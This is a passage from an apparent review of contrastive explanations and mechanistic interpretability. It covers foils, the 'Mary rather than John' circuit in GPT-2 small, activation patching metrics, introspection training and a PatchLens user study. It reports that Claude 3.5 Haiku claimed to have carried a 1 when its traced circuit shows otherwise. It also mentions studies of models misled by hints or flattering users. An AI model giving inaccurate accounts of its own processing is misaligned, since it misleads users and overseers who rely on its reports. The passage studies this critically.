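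Adding a foil did not always help. In one set of sentences, where a noun had to agree with "this", "that", "these" or "those" just before it, a foil made one gradient method much worse on GPT-2, raising the average number of wrong words ranked too high from 0.04 to 1.56. Plain explanations tend to favour the last word of the prompt, so they may have been right here by luck. Yin and Neubig found that foils generally helped more when the evidence was further back. The test assumes that the model relies on the same evidence as a grammarian, so it measures whether an explanation is sensible more than whether it is faithful.

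They then asked whether a foil helps people predict the model's choice. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw prompts with two possible next words and chose the one they thought GPT-2 had preferred. They gave 4,000 answers, about 800 for each kind of explanation. The model was right on half the prompts, so the students could not do well just by picking the correct word.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Correct when the model was wrong | Explanations that students called useful |
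|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient method, no foil | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient method, with foil | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig conclude that foils help, and their statistical model estimates a gain of 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, which only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. That is 12 or 13 more correct answers out of 800, from ten students with unusual expertise. The students always chose between two words on the screen, so they knew the alternative even when the explanation had no foil. With the erasure method, the foil changed their opinion of the explanations much more than it changed their accuracy. When the language model had made a mistake, none of the explanations brought their accuracy far above the 50% expected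 from guessing.

A later study, *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023), cast doubt on the idea that a foil makes explanations more like those people give. The researchers had people mark the words in 100 biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or why they were a nurse rather than a physician. With a foil, people marked four words on average instead of eight, but the two sets of markings agreed about as well as those of different people answering the same question. Explanations extracted from models hardly changed with a foil, and matched the human markings equally well either way. The researchers conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

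The halving fits Miller's finding that people select a few causes from many. The task may explain why nothing else changed. All five occupations in the study were medical, so a person asked "why a nurse?" could easily guess what kind of alternative was meant. In a test with only two categories, explanations with and without a foil agreed almost perfectly, as expected when only one foil is possible. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so the foil could matter much more.

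One explanation can cover many foils. Yin and Neubig took common words as facts, compared each with 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils whose explanations relied on similar parts of the text. For "he", female pronouns formed one group. For "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "English" formed another. An explanation of why GPT-2 wrote "black" rather than "green" will therefore often also apply to "red", but not to "English".

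### "Mary" rather than "John"

The contrastive direction shows which part of the final activation separates two words, but not how the network produced it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 small, whose final activation has 768 entries. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text ends at "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They measured success by subtracting the other name's logit from the correct name's, which here is logit(Mary) − logit(John). This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences with varying names, places and objects, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

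GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each word, it gives a weight to that word and every earlier one, and it adds information from the heavily weighted words to the current activation. Researchers say that the head attends to those words. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven types:

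| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Together, signal the same repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the end of the prompt, pick up this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
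| Name movers | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when researchers switch off the ordinary name movers |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. This is a contrastive explanation in Lipton's sense. Both names are in the prompt, so their presence cannot explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John". But "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, and the circuit turns this into a difference between their logits.

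Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This tests understanding in a similar way to asking Kim's boy what would have happened without the greenhouse gases. But Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model handles them.

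Wang and colleagues also switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its activation with an average. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference, but this does not show that the list of heads is complete. When they switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model's score, although it was easier to show that it was incomplete. In the hardest test, they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Several circuits may therefore pass the same basic check.

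### The prompt as a second contrast

"John" is the foil for the output, but activation patching also needs a contrast between two inputs: an ordinary one, called the clean prompt, and an altered one, called the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced the three names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol", which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition. They patched one head at a time, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and checked whether the logit difference fell. To find the links between heads, they let each patch affect only one path through the network.

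Other researchers patch in the opposite direction. They run the corrupted prompt and put back one clean activation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure how much of the lost logit difference (LD) this recovers:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 3.5. If Mary is the one who gives the drink in the corrupted prompt, the model should prefer "John", and the difference might be −3.5. If restoring one head brings the difference to 0, the recovery is (0 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

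*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of patching matters when heads work together, using the same two structures as the house fire. If a behaviour needs two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one leaves it intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real causes. The backup name movers are an imperfect example of the second structure, since backups usually make up for only part of the loss.

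The choice of corrupted prompt determines which causes patching can find. The table below gives examples for the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda, plus one from Makelov and colleagues that reverses the first two names.

| Corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, who comes second | Where the model represents the answer's name and its position |
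| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, who comes first, as Mary did | The answer's name but not its position |
| John and Mary … John | The answer is still Mary, who now comes second | The answer's position but not its name |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name appears twice | How the model detects the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names are different | Every component that deals with the names |

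Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which names to change in the prompt can hide a major part of the circuit. When they changed only the final name and patched whole heads, they detected just one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to start with small changes to the prompt, which show what each component responds to. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. They add that the results apply only to the kinds of prompt the researcher used.

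Even a patch that changes the answer in the expected way may not reveal the normal cause. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three middle units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal use, so the signal passes through the third. For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching in values from an input of 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the activations to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, as it would if the patch had changed the third unit to 3, but here the patch works by activating the second unit, which is normally zero.

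The same effect appears in GPT-2 small. A block of units between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers seems to play little part in the task. Patching one direction in this block cut the logit difference between the names by 47% on average, but patching the whole block, which includes that direction, increased the difference by 8%. Someone who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the block gives the model the position of each name.

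### Probability or logit difference

Researchers also have to choose how to score the effect of a patch. Zhang and Nanda compared two measures in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the correct answer and the logit difference. The clean prompts took the form "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted ones named another landmark, such as the Colosseum. An earlier study by Kevin Meng and colleagues had located the recall of such facts at the last token of the landmark's name. The total effect of patching there was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens of the name when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

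When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the name with random noise instead of swapping it, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. The last token looked more important with probability, and the middle tokens did with logit difference. Meng and colleagues had used noise and probability. The network was the same throughout, so a claim about where it recalls a fact means little without the measure and the corrupted prompt.

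The two measures disagree because probabilities do not rise evenly with logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They found both negative name movers using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

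Both papers therefore favour the logit difference, but it can rise either because the correct answer's logit rises or because the foil's falls. A corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the foil, so a patch that simply damages the model may lower the foil's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately and computing several measures, since agreement between measures is better evidence than any one alone.

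### Foils for real mistakes

Researchers designed the short sentences in these experiments to have an obvious foil and a matching corrupted prompt. Mistakes in ordinary use seldom have either. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. They used no corrupted prompt, and their method divides the logit difference among the input words and the activations at each layer.

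To find a foil for each failure, Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and a replacement that would have put it back on course. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. Only 17% of failures on agent tasks met these conditions, as did about 20% of those in programming and instruction following and 41% of those in mathematics. For most failures, then, they could not cleanly ask "why this token rather than that one?" Some mistakes build up over several steps, and they suggest comparing whole phrases or steps in future.

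For failures that did have a foil, the results were often informative. In one case, the user had asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instructions had not counted against the comma in this model, though it did in a model with 4 billion parameters. On three of the four tests, the input words alone revealed a likely reason for most of the failures that had a foil, usually that the model had given too little weight to something relevant. Hiding about two of the highest-scoring input words was typically enough to change the model's choice, which is some evidence that the scores were faithful.

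The method had more difficulty with mathematics. In one calculation, a model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of the correct 1. The foil was clear, but the method could not explain the error. Tan and colleagues think explaining it would require tracing the calculation through individual units.

Researchers have since used foils to explain other kinds of model. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) adapts the method to speech recognition to identify which parts of a recording led a program to transcribe one word instead of another. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) studies models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. For each prompt, it fixes the correct answer and its strongest rival before any intervention, because the rival could otherwise change during the experiment. It also treats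 the choice of score and intervention as part of the explanation being tested.

### What the name circuit leaves unexplained

Someone might ask why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" rather than "the", since John could have given the drink to the shopkeeper. The circuit explains little about this choice. A head that raised the logits of all names equally would be an important part of the answer, but it would add nothing to logit(Mary) − logit(John), just as the first entry in the toy example added nothing to "barking" rather than "crying". Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it keeps such heads out of the circuit. The corrupted prompts also hide them, because "Alice and Bob … Carol" calls for a name as much as the original does, so a head that detects the need for a name would behave much the same in both runs.

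This gap affects many of the model's actual predictions. The correct name beats the other name 99.3% of the time, but its average probability is only 49%, and most of the rest must go to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has 79.7% accuracy on this task. Accuracy is most likely lower than 99.3% because some third word often beats both names, and a circuit that explains "Mary" rather than "John" does not explain those errors.

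The answer to the original question is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. When they switched off all the other processing blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, but they left the role of those blocks to future work. They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found signs of a more complicated mechanism, so the circuit may not carry over even to a closely related model.

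Researchers could cover more questions by testing one foil from each of Yin and Neubig's groups, such as another name, a pronoun and an article. Each foil would need its own corrupted prompts. A user who asks "why Mary?" will rarely say which foil they have in mind. If they mean "rather than John", a researcher can point to the repeated name, but if they mean "rather than the shopkeeper", the researcher has to run new experiments and then explain whatever circuit they find in sentences the user can follow.

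## Turning a mechanism into sentences: the case of a model that adds two numbers

A researcher who has traced a circuit has a diagram, but most people who ask "why?" want a sentence or two. That explanation may be false about what the network did, or it may be true but leave out an important cause or mean nothing to the reader. These failures need different remedies, and any of them can be hard to notice when the explanation is fluent.

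### Two accounts of 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered "95". When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. By the standards in Miller's review, this is a good explanation because it is short, causal and matches what most listeners learned at school.

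The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had also traced the features behind the answer. They found two paths running in parallel:

- size: features for "add something near 57" activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates features for "the sum is near 92";
- last digit: features for a number ending in 9 help to activate a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which activates features for "the sum ends in 5".

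The paths then combine. 95 is much closer to 92 than any other number ending in 5. The last-digit path resembles the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart, but neither path carries a 1. The tens digit comes instead from the estimate of size.

The two accounts agree on some contrastive questions. In both, the answer was 95 rather than 94 because 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the reason it was 95 rather than 85 is the carried 1 in the schoolbook account and the estimate near 92 in the circuit.

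Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a reason to believe the answer, and the schoolbook steps do prove that 95 is right. It would have been true to write "you can get this by carrying the 1", but the model wrote that it had carried the 1, which is a claim about its own processing, and the evidence is against it.

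### How the researchers tested the circuit

The two paths come from a replacement model, a second network the researchers trained to imitate Claude, using 30 million features that are easier to label than the original units. To label the features for addition, they recorded when each was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, dropped the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

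Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91.

A cleaner result came from a citation of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model had to supply the year of volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the right year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active too, although nothing in the text looked like a sum. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

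These tests support the two paths but do not show that they are the whole mechanism. The researchers say their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model does. The part the tools missed could still include a carry.

Research on other models has found similar parts but has not settled the question of the carry. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B. *MIB* (2025) looked for a "carry the one" variable in a Llama model and at first seemed to find it, but in the test sums the carry always changed with the tens digit of the answer. With random sums, which break this link, the test failed completely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) changed one digit of an answer by intervening inside a model and concluded that separate mechanisms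 probably handle the carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) points out that nobody has yet found an internal representation that changes a digit and updates the carry correctly. He therefore doubts that the known circuits capture what models do when they add.

### What each account lets people predict

Kim's test of an explanation is what the listener can do with it afterwards. The answer here depends on the listener.

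| Listener and question | Schoolbook account | Two-path account |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil: what is 47 + 38? | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; so 85 | A number ending in 5, probably in the eighties |
| User: could the model get 32 + 57 wrong by ten? | Not by forgetting a carry, as there is none | Yes, if its estimate of size is poor |
| Researcher: what if the last-digit feature for 6 + 9 in 36 + 59 is replaced with one for 1 + 3? | 84, because the carry disappears | 94, because the size path still points to about 92 |

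The schoolbook account is more useful to a pupil, even though it is false of the model, because the two-path account doesn't explain how to make an estimate close enough to choose between 75, 85 and 95. A researcher is better off with the circuit, which predicts the results of interventions. It also led to the discovery that the model adds 6 and 9 in a journal citation, which the schoolbook account gives no reason to expect.

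A teacher who hears a pupil explain carrying can expect the pupil to get other sums right. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference works for people because the ability to explain something and the ability to do it usually go together. In a language model, the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms, so a clear account of carrying gives users weak evidence that the model's next sum will be correct.

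The false account may still help a user guess where mistakes will occur. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied long sums, typically with about 75 columns, and found that many errors involved one kind of carry, which occurs in about a fifth of columns. These errors often looked as if each such carry had the same independent chance of going wrong. If that chance were 1%, a sum with 15 such carries would have none of these errors about 86% of the time.

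Such errors don't prove that the model was carrying, though. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry, but this assumes that the model adds column by column. If the two-path model's estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A pupil who forgot the carry would also write 85.

The schoolbook account may be closer to the truth when a model writes out its working. Dalton studied this in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. When he stopped the final version from attending to its own written statements about carries, its later predictions changed more than when he hid randomly chosen statements. He could also read the carry from the model's activations, but he couldn't control it there. In 64 test pairs, one method of changing the internal carry produced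 the expected answer 12.5% of the time in the final version, and another never did. The written carries therefore seem to matter, though it remains unclear how the model handles the carry internally. Claude had to answer in one word, so it had no written steps to use.

Anthropic's summary for the public, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes one path that approximates the answer and another that works out the last digit. The summary is faithful to the research and easy to follow, but it leaves out the table-like features, so a reader could not use it to predict the change from 1995 to 1998. That omission is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the model adds as people do. Such summaries are also slow to produce. Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

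### Six attention heads in one sentence

In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) automated the written explanation of GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" rather than "John". His program uses activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for this choice, then has a language model write a sentence or two about them. Across 50 prompts, six heads accounted for 61.4% of the patching effect on the logit difference between the two names.

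Mahale scored the faithfulness of citing these six heads with three measures:

sufficiency = (sum of the cited heads' contributions) / (original logit difference)

comprehensiveness = 1 − (logit difference with the cited heads switched off) / (original logit difference)

F1 = 2 × sufficiency × comprehensiveness / (sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

Sufficiency measures whether the cited heads are enough to account for the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much of the prediction disappears without them. F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low.

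| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six found by patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six chosen by their attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ because the network has backup heads. Suppose the cited heads supply the full logit difference of 3, but if we switch them off, other heads supply 2.34. Sufficiency is then 100%, but comprehensiveness is 1 − 2.34/3, or 22%.

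The sufficiency figure doesn't show that the six heads could do the task alone, because the formula only adds up their contributions. Mahale doesn't explain how heads with 61.4% of the effect can score 100%, or why the score was exactly 100% for every prompt. A cap on the score might be the reason.

The comparison with random heads is a bigger problem. Mahale emphasises that his method's F1 is 75% higher than that of heads chosen by attention, but it is only 0.4 points higher than that of random heads. Switching off random heads even did slightly more damage than switching off the cited ones. That difference may be noise, because comprehensiveness varied widely between prompts. Still, a measure that barely distinguishes a known circuit from randomly chosen heads is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

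These scores also apply to the set of six heads, not to the sentences. In Mahale's example, the generated sentence names only one head, L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), and explains "Mary" by the head giving 66.5% of its attention to Mary and 7.0% to John. The sentence doesn't mention that John's name appears twice, which is why the circuit directs attention away from him.

Mahale rated the quality of the sentences separately, giving points for mentioning specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted word, the recipient and the giver. The generated sentences scored 99%, and sentences made from a fixed template scored 60%. Under these rules, "GPT-2 chose Mary because John had already appeared twice" would also score 60%, since it names both people but no heads or percentages. Most readers would probably learn more from it. Mahale did not test the sentences on readers, which he lists as a limitation.

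The sentence about L9H9 leaves out the other heads and the repeated name, which an engineer who knows the circuit would want. Someone who has never heard of an attention head can't use the sentence at all, and adding five more heads would make it worse. Claude's sentence about carrying has neither problem, but it describes steps that the model apparently did not take, so clearer wording could not fix it.

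### Training a model to explain itself

If models explain badly because they learned from people's explanations, researchers could train them on facts about themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this with three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025). They ran experiments on a target model, turned the results into short answers, and trained an explainer model to give those answers. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model.

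One question was what kinds of text activate a given feature, which the explainer received as a list of numbers in place of a word. Another was whether activation patching would change the target's answer, and to what. For example, the prompt might be "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers might patch in an activation from the same sentence about Rome. The last question was whether the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint at the end, such as "Hint: A", were removed, and what the new answer would be.

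The table shows how often explainers got the whole answer right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the largest difference. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers designed the test so that about half of the answers would change. When the task was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, compared with at most 74.1 for a much larger Llama model and 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, which makes it easier to train them to explain those workings.

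The questions about hints are the closest to what a user might ask. The answers are counterfactual explanations, which a user can understand without knowing anything about activations. But about one in six of these answers was wrong, as were more than a third of the patching predictions, and a user can't tell from the wording which ones are wrong. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Their explainers also describe the model as it was before the training, and that training may have changed the model's behaviour.

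In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined that last problem. They trained models on explanations of their earlier behaviour while discouraging changes in that behaviour, but some of it changed anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for flattering judgements of a user's conduct, and 63% for refusals. When training did not discourage these changes, explanations matched the old behaviour better.

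They also patched activations in the model trained on hints. Patches that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 when the training had not kept behaviour stable. The explanation therefore seems to draw on much of the same processing as the answer, a connection that Claude's account of carrying lacked.

Researchers dispute whether this amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined studies in which models not trained for the task predicted labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better, so the models could have made their predictions without using their internal states. The paper left out models trained for the task, since training may add a task-specific mechanism. A user who wants to know whether a hint mattered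 needs only a correct answer, whatever its source. The source matters more to someone checking an unfamiliar model, because an explainer that relies on clues in the input could fail when the model behaves unexpectedly.

Accurate self-reports can also be useless to most people. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report the activation of a particular unit at a particular word. A perfect report would be a number that only a researcher could interpret.

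### Readable text that may not be true

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced autoencoders that produce ordinary English instead. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

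Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this rewards text for identifying an activation, even if the text doesn't describe what the activation does. A code word could pass the test if both copies used it consistently. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which training began with deliberately bad descriptions, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, 99.3% of the system's statements were still implausible, yet the system rebuilt activations almost as well as one that had started with plausible descriptions.

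These descriptions, too, can be useful without being true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that standard training made the descriptions better for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different training signal that keeps the improvement in prediction and slows the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a model had been misled by a hint or had made something up. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them.

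Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and confirm them by other methods before relying on them, but a person who receives a single description has no such check.

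## Two trials that put mechanistic tools in front of non-experts

Researchers can let non-experts examine a model themselves with mechanistic tools, instead of writing explanations for them. Two teams tried this in 2026, one with activation patching and the other with circuit graphs.

### Patching a model by dragging a cell

PatchLens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a web application for people with no training in AI research. It combines two techniques. One of them, the logit lens, takes the weights that normally score words from the final activation and applies them to activations from earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. PatchLens puts the results in a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows its top-scoring token, and clicking on it shows the next best ones.

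The other technique is activation patching. Suppose a user runs two prompts on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The first is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model predicts "Paris". The second names the Colosseum instead, and the model predicts "Rome". In the first grid, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The user drags this cell onto the last token of "Colosseum" at the same layer in the second grid. A third grid shows the patched run, in which the model predicts "Paris".

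Changing one activation switched the answer, so the user has now found part of why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris". The logit lens alone could not have shown this, because a word can rank highly in a cell without affecting the output, like the number of eyes in the toy network. But a single patch does not show that the information is only in that cell, or that the same cell matters for other landmarks. Researchers would repeat the patch across many layers, positions and prompts, but PatchLens allows only one patch at a time.

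### What 13 philosophy students made of the logit lens

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students ran short pieces of code to use the logit lens. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" that ended with "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

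The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion from this, and others had the same difficulty. They could ask a question and write one prompt, but struggled to design a set of prompts that would answer it. Several said they had no opinion of the technique, or trusted it because of their contact with the workshop's staff rather than because of its output. Some doubted that the results applied to the chatbots they knew, since the workshop used a model that only continues text.

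Most of the students reported that they now understood more about how models write. Those who had been most confident at the start became less confident that they could explain it. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as the students gaining a more realistic view of what they knew. That is plausible, as these students also made competent observations, but the workshop had no knowledge test that could confirm it.

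### PatchLens against an interactive diagram

Lincroft and colleagues then recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how it works. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens, with a guided tutorial, or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive diagram of the parts of GPT-2. Of the 61 people in the analysis, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

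| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

Scores were 1.22 questions lower with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer (95% interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher). About a quarter of the gap came from one question whose answers all mentioned the model's "weights", a word that the PatchLens tutorial never used. When the researchers put back six people they had excluded, mostly for misreporting their background or for irregularities in the study, the gap shrank to 0.54 questions.

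Guessing would have given about 3 correct answers, so both groups knew something about language models by the end. But nobody took the test beforehand and every group had a tool, so the trial can't show how much of this knowledge came from either tool.

The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, although the PatchLens group scored lower. The researchers rescaled the ratings to compare them with accuracy on nine learning objectives. Ratings exceeded accuracy on six objectives in the PatchLens group and on one in the other group. This looks like overconfidence, but a rating of 3 out of 5 has no exact equivalent in test marks, and 15 people gave themselves the same rating for every objective.

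One item was directly about contrastive explanation. Before and after using the tool, participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether they could explain why a model "produced a particular response rather than a different one". Nobody chose 5 at the start. More people raised their rating in the PatchLens group than in the Transformer Explainer group. The same number in each group lowered it, so the groups differed mainly in how many people gave the same rating twice.

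After adjusting for the first rating, the odds of a higher final rating were 1.56 times as high with PatchLens as with the other tool. The 95% interval was 0.57 to 4.30, so PatchLens might have nearly halved those odds or more than quadrupled them. Since everyone used one of the tools, any rise in ratings common to both groups could have come from spending an hour thinking about language models.

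This item measured confidence, and none of the 13 test questions checked whether participants could explain why the model gave a particular response rather than an alternative. In a better test, similar to Kim's, participants would see two new prompts and predict which patch would change the answer, and to what.

One test question asked what a chatbot produces when it explains its own answer. The correct choice was newly generated text that sounds plausible but does not come from a record of the model's internal steps. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was an example. This question and another, about a model that says it is 99% sure, together tested one of the three learning objectives on which PatchLens users scored lowest.

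Users found PatchLens less mentally demanding. Ten of its 32 users rated the mental demand below 7, compared with two of 29 Transformer Explainer users, and the difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.009). In written comments, 45% of the Transformer Explainer group complained about jargon or assumed knowledge, compared with about 10% of the PatchLens group. PatchLens users more often had trouble with the controls. One spent a long time trying to drag a cell and doubted that it had ever worked. A patch that changes nothing can be a useful result for a researcher, but a beginner can't easily distinguish it from a mistake or a broken tool.

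The groups differed most in what they tried. PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, many of them adapted from a pattern in the tutorial, and Transformer Explainer users wrote one. After an exercise showing that a model has only the information in its prompt, one person wrote "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This is a sensible experiment that anyone could repeat with any chatbot. However, the PatchLens tutorial suggested trying new prompts, and its grid stays empty without one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The difference may therefore reflect the design of the tutorial more than the value of seeing inside a model.

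### Circuit graphs with written explanations

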